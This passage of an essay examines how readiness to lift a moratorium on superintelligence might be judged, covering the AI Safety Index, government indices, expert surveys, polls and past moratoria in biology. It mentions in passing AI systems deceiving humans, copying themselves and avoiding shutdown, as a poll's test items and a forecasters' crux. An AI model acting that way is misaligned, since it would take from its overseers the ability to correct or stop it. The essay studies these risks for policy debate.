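In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), each with a C. Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grade boundaries matter here too, since the institute appears to round down. Anthropic's 2.66 earned a C+ (2.3), although it is much closer to a B- (2.7).

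The index does bear on safe development, since it covers how companies assess risks, what their safety frameworks require, how they govern themselves and whether they have a credible plan for controlling very capable systems. The industry scored lowest on the last of these, which the institute calls existential safety. The report's text gives the highest grade in this domain as C-, but the table shows nothing above a D+, and six of the nine companies got an F. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause on their own if they approached certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built anything durable to replace it.

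No one has validated these grades against outcomes, and doing so would be hard. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model behaves in use. Researchers could compare the grades with the number of serious incidents at each company, but nine companies are a tiny sample, and the most capable models may cause more trouble however careful their makers are. A company that looks hard for incidents and publishes them would also seem more dangerous than one that does neither, just as countries that tested widely for Covid-19 early in the pandemic seemed to have more of the disease.

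The grades are therefore best understood as the informed opinions of seven people about practices that seem sensible. One of the seven, Stuart Russell, signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, and the institute that runs the index also organised that statement. A company might object to this overlap, although its critics could reply that anyone can check the evidence. A more basic limit is that the index grades only developers, so even straight A's would not show whether governments could enforce a rule or prevent misuse.

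### Indices for governments

Several organisations score governments on AI, but most of them don't measure how mature institutions are. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index rates 174 economies on digital infrastructure, workers' skills and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. In figures published in 2024, Singapore came first with about 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the United States scored about 0.77. Rich economies averaged 0.68 and low-income ones 0.32.

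These scores help show which countries can adopt AI and benefit from it. Even the regulation score draws on how easily the law adapts to digital businesses, which is different from whether a regulator could stop a dangerous training run. The Government AI Readiness Index, from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, has a similar focus. It originally measured how ready governments were to use AI in public services, and its 2024 edition ranked the United States first among 188 countries.

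Adoption has some bearing on safety, since a government with no technical staff would struggle to regulate anyone. But a government could rise in both rankings without getting any better at handling a catastrophe.

General indicators of governance look more promising after the Covid-19 studies, in which government effectiveness and low corruption did well. The best known are the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which combine surveys and expert assessments for more than 200 economies. They cover accountability, political stability, government effectiveness, regulatory quality, the rule of law and control of corruption. Singapore has long ranked at or near the top for government effectiveness.

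For many years, however, the Bank rescaled these indicators annually so that the world average was always zero. A country could see whether it had improved relative to others, but the average could not show whether governments in general had become more mature, which someone waiting for humanity to mature would want to know. Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index does allow comparisons over time, and its world average was 43 out of 100 in both 2012 and 2024.

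All of these indicators also describe countries one at a time. Two well-run states can still race each other to build a dangerous technology, and each may do so more effectively because it is well run. An index for the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would need to cover the relationship between the United States and China, including whether each has allowed inspections and kept earlier promises. Researchers could score this, but with only two main parties, they would have no large sample to test the score on.

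### Averages and the weakest link

An average lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Sometimes this is right, as when a country with slow contact tracing compensates to some extent by testing more people. But suppose an index has six equally weighted categories and a country scores 90 on five of them and 0 on the sixth. Its average is 75, which is inside the top band of the 2019 health index. If the zero is for detecting outbreaks, the country may not use its other strengths until it is too late.

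The AI Safety Index has this problem. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety, and a plain average of its six domain grades is about 2.55, close to the published score. If each company were graded by its worst domain instead, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six would fail. Anthropic also gave up its general promise to pause between the previous edition and the July 2026 one, but any marks the reviewers took off for this were too few to change its overall grade of C+.

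Similarly, if any one developer could cause a global catastrophe, the average grade across companies is nearly irrelevant, and we should look at the least careful developer able to build the dangerous system. This may not be the company with the lowest grade, since a careless company with weak models may be harmless for now.

Index makers can instead use a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the appropriate root, so that a single zero brings the whole result to zero. They can also set a minimum for each indicator or use the lowest score, though with the lowest score one mistaken entry can determine the result. None of these formulas can make up for an indicator missing from the index. Using the lowest score would still have put the United States first in the health index, because its lowest category score, 73.8, was the highest among the 36 countries that Abbey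 and colleagues list.

### When money depends on the score

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

Suppose an index gives points for a published pandemic plan. At first, the governments that publish plans are mostly those that take epidemics seriously, so a plan is a fair sign of preparedness. Then a development bank ties cheap loans to the score. More governments publish plans, because consultants can write one in a few weeks, while training epidemiologists takes years and costs a lot. Every answer in the index may still be true, but a plan no longer shows which governments take epidemics seriously.

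The people who run an index can come under pressure too. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company, and governments competed for higher places, partly to attract investment. In 2021 the Bank abandoned the report after finding irregularities in its data. Outside investigators concluded that staff had changed China's figures for the 2018 edition under pressure from the Bank's leaders, who were then seeking more capital from member governments. The changes kept China at 78th place, when it would otherwise have fallen to 85th.

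A great deal of money would depend on a score that decided whether anyone could build advanced AI. Companies could publish safety frameworks they did not intend to follow, and governments could set up regulators with impressive powers but hardly any staff. Governments that feared falling behind would also have a motive to score a rival too low, or to argue over the weights until the result suited them.

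Pressure can sometimes help. The Future of Life Institute wants its grades to embarrass companies into doing better, and some of the resulting improvements may be real. The institute reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) that five leading companies had taken part in its survey for the first time. But answering a survey takes little effort, so we would expect companies to do it first whether or not they went on to make harder changes.

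The best defence is probably to test abilities that are hard to fake. An inspector could turn up unannounced and ask a regulator to trace a particular shipment of AI chips, or to stop a company's training run by the end of the day. Regulators would no doubt prepare for such visits, but much of that preparation would be learning to do the job.

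## How would expert consensus and public consent be established?

The two conditions in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in, are harder to observe than a regulator tracing a shipment of chips, because they concern what people think. To establish either, somebody has to choose whom to ask, what to ask them, and how much agreement is enough.

### How climate scientists measured agreement

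The best-studied scientific consensus is about climate change. In 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes examined 928 abstracts of papers on the subject, and none rejected the view that humans had caused most of the recent warming. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues examined nearly 12,000 abstracts. About two thirds took no position, and 97% of the rest agreed that humans were causing warming. In a 2009 survey by Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman, 82% of earth scientists called human activity a significant cause of changing temperatures, as did 75 of the 77 active climate specialists.

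These researchers were asking what caused something that had already happened, and scientists could check the answer against temperature records and the physics of gases. The statement's condition requires a forecast about a machine nobody has built. Counting papers would not work, because a typical AI safety paper reports how a method performed on an existing model and contains no position on superintelligence.

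The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, tells its authors to rate evidence and agreement separately. A claim that everyone accepts on limited evidence therefore does not receive the highest confidence rating. AI researchers working under the draft treaty could easily end up agreeing on limited evidence, since they could not fully test a control method.

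The exact proposition also matters a great deal. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the latest results from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When they were asked when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. The answers are 56 years apart, although the two events sound nearly the same.

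### Who counts as an expert?

Agreement rose in Doran and Zimmerman's survey as they narrowed the group to specialists. With AI, the result depends on which specialists are surveyed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that many skilled machine-learning researchers knew little about the central ideas of AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. Those least familiar with such ideas were the least worried.

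People who already worry about AI are more likely to learn the vocabulary, and people who think the risk is small seldom make a career of reducing it. This selection weakens the argument, which supporters of waiting can make, that ignorance explains the complacency. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case. Before the event, at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 40–60%, while the median answer among AI researchers in 2023, to a slightly different question, was 5%.

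Experts' employers complicate the choice further. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) says we should be sceptical of people who assess a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. That would count against researchers whose shares gain value if development continues, and perhaps against staff at nonprofits that raise money by warning of danger. But excluding AI companies' researchers would leave out many of the people who have worked with the newest systems. AI Impacts probably under-represents them already, because it finds respondents through leading journals and conferences, where the companies now publish less.

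A reasonable compromise would be to count company and independent researchers separately and require agreement in both groups. The independent researchers would need enough access to the systems to form their own view.

### Months of argument

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, still disagreed widely about the risk from AI after debating it. They were 80 experts on various global risks and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts alone, then debated in teams and revised them. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Individual forecasts ranged from less than one in a million to more than one in three.

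The institute later compared some of the short-term forecasts with events. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Both groups had badly underestimated the pace of progress, which is a reason not to trust either group's forecasts about AI very much, but it does not show which group was closer on extinction.

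In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics for an eight-week adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. They also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. The best one was whether independent testers would find, by 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

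The two sides were much closer about the distant future. The concerned group put the chance of a broad set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how quickly things could go wrong. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, and eight weeks of argument did little to change their minds. A moratorium that ends only when such people agree might have to last until events show who was right.

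In a Delphi study, experts seek agreement by answering anonymously, seeing a summary of the group's answers and then answering again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method with 272 experts to rank the risks of AI. But experts may move towards the middle because they have learned something or only because they dislike standing out. Ranking risks is also easier than agreeing that one of them is acceptably low.

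### What AI researchers think now

AI Impacts carried out its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It invited 19,874 researchers, about 10% of whom replied, and analysed 1,580 responses. It asked them for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of researchers answered at least 10%.

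O'Donovan and colleagues got quite different results when they surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, with a response rate of 7.6%. They asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, while malicious use was the most common answer, at about 11%. Some 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. They object that the AI Impacts question treats researchers as prophets and hides how varied their concerns are.

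The two results are compatible, since someone can put the chance of disaster at 10% and still worry more about fraud. But they would lead to very different headlines about what AI researchers believe, and neither shows what researchers want done. When AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a smaller and more recent survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which almost 40% wanted the most advanced systems slowed down.

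The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel, which had about 340 experts when it began in 2025. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a round held in May and June 2026, which defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. The round also covered a much smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Experts put the chance of this at 62%, superforecasters at 70% and members of the public at 35%.

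Answers to even these precise questions can be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of the panellists would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%. The institute's report at first presented this as the probability of that scenario. A critic's complaint, recorded under *Introducing LEAP*, led the institute to restore the original wording.

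Suppose a treaty body required 90% of researchers to put the risk below 1%. The AI Impacts survey results would fall far short, since at most 49% of respondents put it below even 10%. But the survey was about AI in general. A researcher might put the overall risk at 20% because she expects a reckless race, and still think that one careful project using a proven method would be safe. To test the statement's condition, someone would have to describe a particular project and ask researchers about its risk.

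### What the 64% agreed to

The public opinion figure that campaigners cite most often comes from a poll that the Future of Life Institute published alongside its statement. The pollster's report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), covers 2,000 American adults surveyed between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents read a description that defined "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, and said that proponents argued for enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks.

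The report groups answers to its key question, "Opinion on how advanced AI should be developed", as 64% "not bought in", 16% ambiguous and 16% "bought in". The 64% combines two different views. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, while 34% would allow it once somebody had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. Only the 34% were asking for anything like a readiness criterion.

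Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible" as supporting the status quo of fast, unregulated development. But about 11% more wanted development through normal business processes, which could also be called the status quo. In the press release, Hardin quotes Max Tegmark as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That 95% includes this 11%, as well as people with no clear view.

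Opposition was higher among people who scored well on a test of what AI can already do (72%) than among those who scored badly (49%). The institute takes this as a sign that knowledge makes people more cautious. But the test gave points for knowing that AI can deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so people who had heard the most alarming news would tend to score higher. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more likely than others to be supportive.

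Newer American polls had broadly similar results. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reported that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Britain, YouGov polled 2,344 adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, and 60% favoured a ban on AI smarter than humans.

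Opinion varies more widely across the world. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, but only 16% in South Korea were. Americans could not give or refuse consent to superintelligence on behalf of Koreans, who would face the same danger.

### What a poll leaves out

Many people have never thought about superintelligence before a pollster asks about it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023, warned that such questions may produce "pseudo-opinions", answers people make up on the spot. Wording then affects the results. In a YouGov poll that briefly mentioned the opposing view, 60% supported a pause on some AI research and 21% opposed it. Rethink Priorities used wording it considered more neutral and found 51% in support and 25% opposed.

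Pollsters also rarely make people choose between things they want. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 64% supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, and at least as many supported regulating AI like software, so at least 28% must have supported both. They may have wanted one policy to follow the other, but more likely they were agreeing with two ideas that sounded sensible. A treaty body would need to know which policy people would give up, and whether they would still want a pause if it slowed medical progress.

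Opinions may not last either. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) lists an earlier poll in which 31% of Americans supported developing machines that could outperform people at most work, and 27% opposed it. Those figures are far from the 64% of 2025, although the questions were different. Companies could also try to move opinion the other way. Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Kokotajlo recalling talk at OpenAI of a need to "sell the public on AGI". If an advertising campaign raised approval to 70% just before a vote, it would be hard to say whether the result reflected real consent or only the advertising.

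*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) presents a survey of attitudes to AI governance, but consent is more than an attitude. For example, a patient who tells a researcher that she approves of surgery has not authorised anyone to operate on her.

### Letting people deliberate

Some political scientists try to find out what the public would think if it had time to learn. In a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group hears from experts over several days and makes recommendations. In a deliberative poll, researchers question a random sample, let its members study and discuss the subject, and then question them again. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland uses a quicker version, briefing people on AI in an online questionnaire before asking them about policy.

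These methods have given fairly sensible results on ordinary AI. In 2019, two British citizens' juries of 18 members each compared an accurate system that nobody could explain with a less accurate one that could be explained. They preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors, but gave explanations more weight in recruitment and criminal justice. In 2023, Stanford researchers ran a deliberative poll on chatbots with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Meta, which makes chatbots, commissioned it. Participants became somewhat more positive about AI. That same year, a panel of 11 members of the British public followed events around the government's AI safety summit and called for a global body to govern AI that included citizens.

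None of these groups had to decide whether anyone should build superintelligence. The juries could reason from familiar things, such as what a patient wants from a doctor, but an assembly on superintelligence would depend on experts who disagree. Whoever chose the experts would strongly influence the outcome. If each side of the adversarial collaboration supplied half the speakers, the members would hear one group estimate the danger at more than a hundred times the other's figure.

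Deliberation by a few people also does not bind everyone else. Ireland dealt with this by having a citizens' assembly deliberate first and then holding a referendum, which gave the result its authority. In 2017 an assembly of 99 members recommended legal abortion, with 64% in favour of allowing it without restriction as to reasons. In 2018, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. Nobody can hold a worldwide referendum, though, and many governments would not allow an honest national one.

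### Agreement can be wrong

Experts can agree about a dangerous machine and still be badly mistaken. The American physicists who designed the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected it to yield about six megatons when it was tested in March 1954. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing, but it contributed a great deal, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The designers were among the best in the world and had already tested one hydrogen device, in 1952, whereas the builders of the first superintelligence would have no earlier one to learn from.

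A public can also vote to take an unwise risk. In 415 BC the Athenian assembly voted enthusiastically to invade Sicily, and within two years Athens had lost almost the whole force. According to Thucydides, some citizens who disagreed kept quiet because they feared looking unpatriotic, so the vote made support look broader than it was.

So neither condition guarantees a good decision, and the statement does not claim that they do. It is harder to say whether they are necessary. For years after Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed in the early 1980s that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, most specialists dismissed the idea. A rule requiring consensus would have kept patients from an effective cure. Someone could likewise find a sound way to control superintelligence and fail to convince most experts. Anyone defending the rule has to argue that delaying the use of a sound method is a smaller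 mistake than trusting an unsound one.

High thresholds also give minorities a veto. As long as 30% of Americans think that superhuman AI should never be developed, no standard of public approval above 70% can be met, however good the science becomes. If 90% of experts had to agree, slightly more than a tenth could block development, and some of them might work for a company that was behind its competitors and wanted more time. Requiring every country's consent would let one government withhold it until it was given money or territory. A low threshold avoids these vetoes, but at 55% approval, nearly half the public would have to bear a risk it had rejected.

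### Why defenders still want both

Defenders of the conditions can reply that a small minority, the leaders of a few AI companies, already decides. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, complains in Hardin's press release that "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK". Stuart Russell says in the same release that the developers themselves say the technology has a significant chance of causing human extinction. A surgeon needs the patient's permission even for an operation that is very likely to succeed, because the patient is the one who might die. On this view, public consent matters even if it doesn't make the technology safer.

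The analogy with medical consent is good but incomplete. A patient who refuses surgery decides only for herself, but nobody can opt out of superintelligence if others build it. A collective vote therefore has to replace individual consent, and some people will be outvoted. People who hoped advanced AI would cure them could also object that nobody asked their permission to wait. Defenders of waiting can answer that, unlike extinction, a decision to wait is reversible, at least for those still alive.

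The shared danger may also give governments a selfish reason to hold back, even if they care nothing for foreigners' consent. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two of whom are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, model two states that can each race or pause. They set the value of safely winning at 1, call the cost of losing control C, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In a simplified case, a state certain to come first would expect

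0.85 − 0.15C,

which is negative if C is more than about 5.7. Losing control would have to be nearly six times as bad as winning is good, and extinction would presumably qualify.

The result depends heavily on the 15%. If the risk were 1%, C would have to exceed 99. Roussel and colleagues support their figure partly with earlier surveys in which 38% to 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disaster, but those percentages show how many researchers held that view, not how likely disaster is. Governments that trusted the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration would use a far lower number and might feel justified in racing.

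## How did earlier moratoria decide when to end?

Governments that agreed to a moratorium on superintelligence would eventually have to decide whether to end it. Biologists and their funders have faced a similar decision three times since 1974, each time after halting promising work and naming a condition for resuming it. States have faced it under treaties on weapons, pollution and whaling.

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

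In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to defer experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses. The halt would last until researchers had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the altered organisms spreading. It was voluntary, and researchers seem to have kept to it.

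The "or" made the condition much easier to satisfy. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They could not properly evaluate the hazards, because nobody had done the experiments that would reveal them, so they ranked experiments by how dangerous they guessed each would be and matched each rank with a level of containment. For riskier work, the plan called for bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, which nobody had yet bred. The halt ended after seven months on the basis of this plan, though the conference still advised against a few experiments, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the plan into rules for its grantees in 1976, and relaxed them from 1979 after tests suggested that the hazards were smaller than people had feared.

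Supporters of waiting can fairly claim this as a success. The halt was short, nearly everyone observed it, and the rules loosened as evidence came in. But the people who judged whether the condition for ending it had been met mostly wanted to do the experiments themselves, and they kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Cambridge, Massachusetts, provided a partial check on them. When Harvard planned a high-containment laboratory there in 1976, the city council imposed its own halt while a board of local residents studied the risks. After several months the board recommended going ahead with some extra precautions, which is modest evidence that the scientists' judgement had not been merely self-serving.

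### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research here means altering a virus so that it becomes more dangerous or spreads more easily, usually to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. In 2011, two teams reported making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. About forty flu researchers then announced a 60-day pause to give governments time to respond, but it lasted a year.

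The American government imposed a longer moratorium in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. It stopped funding work that researchers could expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Funding would resume once the government had completed a broad deliberation and adopted a new policy. That condition set no standard for how safe the research had to become, and the government could meet it at any time by adopting a policy, whether strict or lax.

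Officials took the deliberation seriously. Consultants produced a risk analysis of about 1,000 pages, though it mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones, partly because data on laboratory accidents were too poor to support absolute estimates. Meanwhile, the NIH exempted about half of the 21 projects it had halted. The pause ended in December 2017, after three years and two months, when the government met its condition exactly as written. The health department had adopted a framework under which a panel reviews the riskiest proposals before anyone funds them.

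The disagreement grew much worse once people began to argue about whether Covid-19 had come from a laboratory. The Biden administration wrote a stricter policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until officials had written a replacement, and gave them 120 days to do it. The United States has now halted much the same research twice, each time pending a new policy.

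### Heritable gene editing and its two conditions

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm used to start a pregnancy, so the child's descendants can inherit the change. In December 2015 the American, British and Chinese science academies held a summit on it in Washington. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, chaired the 12-member organising committee, which included Berg.

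The National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), a committee statement, called clinical use irresponsible "unless and until" two conditions were met. First, the relevant safety and efficacy issues had to be resolved, with risks weighed against benefits and alternatives. Second, there had to be "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". Regulators would also have to oversee any use. The committee found that no proposed use met these criteria, and asked for regular reviews as science and opinion changed.

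The *Statement on Superintelligence* also requires both a technical and a social condition to be met, leaves "broad" undefined and does not appoint anyone to judge whether the conditions have been met. But the consensus required in 2015 concerned a particular application, so a society could approve editing to prevent one fatal disease and refuse everything else. The committee also wanted laboratory research on embryos to continue, provided nobody used them to start a pregnancy. Researchers could therefore gather evidence about safety during the halt. That would be harder under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which also restricts research.

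### How the consensus condition disappeared

In February 2017 a committee of the US academies concluded that clinical trials of heritable genome editing might one day be acceptable. Its co-chair, the bioethicist Alta Charo, said that such editing was not ready but "might be safe enough to try in the future", according to KEDT's *Scientific Panel Says Editing Heritable Human Genes Could Be OK* (2017). *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* (Brokowski, 2018) lists ten conditions from the committee's report, which include a serious disease, no reasonable alternative, long-term follow-up and safeguards against use for enhancement, but not societal consensus.

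Brokowski reviewed 61 statements by governments, companies and learned societies. About 54% declared heritable editing impermissible for the time being, and another 11% did the same but left open allowing it under certain conditions. About four in five encouraged public input, but only five statements encouraged societal consensus. She also reports the German Ethics Council's observation that the prevailing view had shifted from ruling heritable editing out while its risks were unknown to allowing it once researchers had measured them accurately. Knowledge of the risks had gone from being a necessary condition to a sufficient one.

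In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. The news broke as researchers gathered in Hong Kong for a second summit. The organising committee called his work irresponsible, citing an inadequate medical reason, a poorly designed study, ethical failures and a lack of transparency. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. He had ignored both of the 2015 committee's conditions, which it had no means of enforcing. Still, the condemnation may have deterred others, since no other scientist has announced such a birth.

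The committee's conditions were changing too. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) says it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials. It calls for independent oversight, compelling medical need, no reasonable alternative, long-term follow-up and attention to societal effects. It no longer calls for broad consensus, and says public acceptability is likely to vary between jurisdictions. Five of the committee's 14 members had also served on the 2015 committee.

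Four other members of the 2015 committee, including Berg, instead joined a call in *Nature* in March 2019 for countries to suspend all heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years, as Stammzellen NRW's *Call for Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing Published* reports. After that, a country could proceed if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and found broad consensus among its own people. So within four years, the committee's members disagreed about whether to keep the second of their two conditions.

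Governments never formally adopted the five-year halt. Yet *Germline genome editing of human IVF embryos*, a 2024 paper by a medical ethicist, describes a five-year international moratorium and replies to colleagues who thought it was about to expire. A halt based on published appeals has no clear beginning, so people can disagree about when it ends or whether it exists.

A third summit, in London in 2023, set different minimum conditions. The Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) says that heritable editing must meet reasonable standards of safety and efficacy, be legal, and develop under rigorous oversight. The committee judged these conditions unmet and said that public debate had not concluded, but it did not require the debate to end in agreement. *The need to set explicit goals for human germline gene editing* (Geuverink,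 Houtman and colleagues, 2024) describes the same change across international reports, from calls for consensus to calls for strict rules. The group's own public dialogues in the Netherlands still cover whether anyone should use the technology at all, but they aim to clarify where people's values differ.

There are decent reasons for dropping consensus. *Human genome editing: how to prevent rogue actors* raises a practical worry in its subtitle, and doubts that all members of a society will ever agree on questions such as the moral status of embryos. It would give people a chance to be heard without letting disagreement stop the process. But a committee can hear every objection and then do what it had planned. Under the 2015 wording, continued public division was in effect a refusal. None of the later summits claimed that society had reached consensus, or explained why consensus was no longer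 necessary. Supporters of "strong public buy-in" for superintelligence can expect similar pressure on their wording if the technical condition is ever close to being met.

### Safety after eleven years

The safety condition still applies, and researchers have made some progress towards meeting it. Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, describes two studies of base editing, a technique that changes a single letter of DNA without cutting through both strands. Teams at Cambridge and Columbia found that base editing made damage to whole chromosomes less likely. But in some embryos the edit reached only some of the cells, and both teams found unintended changes elsewhere in the genome.

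Better tools may not remove every obstacle. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) explains that testing a few of an embryo's cells cannot show that all of them are correctly edited, and testing all of them destroys the embryo. Laurie Zoloth, an ethicist whom Hunt quotes, adds that nobody can run a trial of a pregnancy without a pregnancy and a child. Some effects might not appear for generations. Nobody could fully test the safety of heritable editing without first going ahead with it, and methods for controlling a superintelligence have the same problem.

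A halt can also keep evidence from the people who would have to judge it. Since December 2015, the US Congress has repeatedly renewed a budget provision that prevents the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of heritable editing. A company that thought it had met the safety condition could not ask the agency to check.

In May 2025 three organisations representing the makers and researchers of cell and gene therapies called for a ten-year global moratorium on embryo editing. *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, 2025) cites safety, the lack of compelling medical need and the absence of ethical consensus. Bruce Levine, a cancer researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, said that scientists lacked the tools to make embryo editing safe "now and for at least the next 10 years". This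 is a forecast of how long the science will take, and the announcement includes no test for deciding in 2035 whether the moratorium should end. In August 2026 *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) again asked for at least ten years, which moves the earliest end to 2036. Tim Hunt, who co-wrote it, headed the Alliance in 2025. The paper would keep the moratorium until robust ethical, legal and global governance frameworks exist.

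Meanwhile, commercial pressure is growing. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three start-ups that were considering gene-edited pregnancies in 2025. One has since closed because its founders fell out, and one of the founders has started another company. About 70 countries ban the practice, and according to Wits University, no country explicitly permits it. South Africa came closest to permitting it when its research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines. The council withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected, and a national dialogue in October 2026 reached no decision.

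### How treaties end

Governments have mostly been no clearer than scientists about when a restriction should end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys nine agreements on arms and the environment, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement of 2015. None sets out criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mainly specify how a state can leave when the purpose is unfulfilled, and some set an expiry date.

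Countries that ban biological weapons do not expect to become wise enough to use them, so they need no test of readiness. An AI moratorium that is meant to end has a different aim, so its drafters would find little in these treaties to copy. Finke proposes that a new body write the conditions for ending the halt while it is in force.

The arms treaties that ended did so because circumstances or interests changed:

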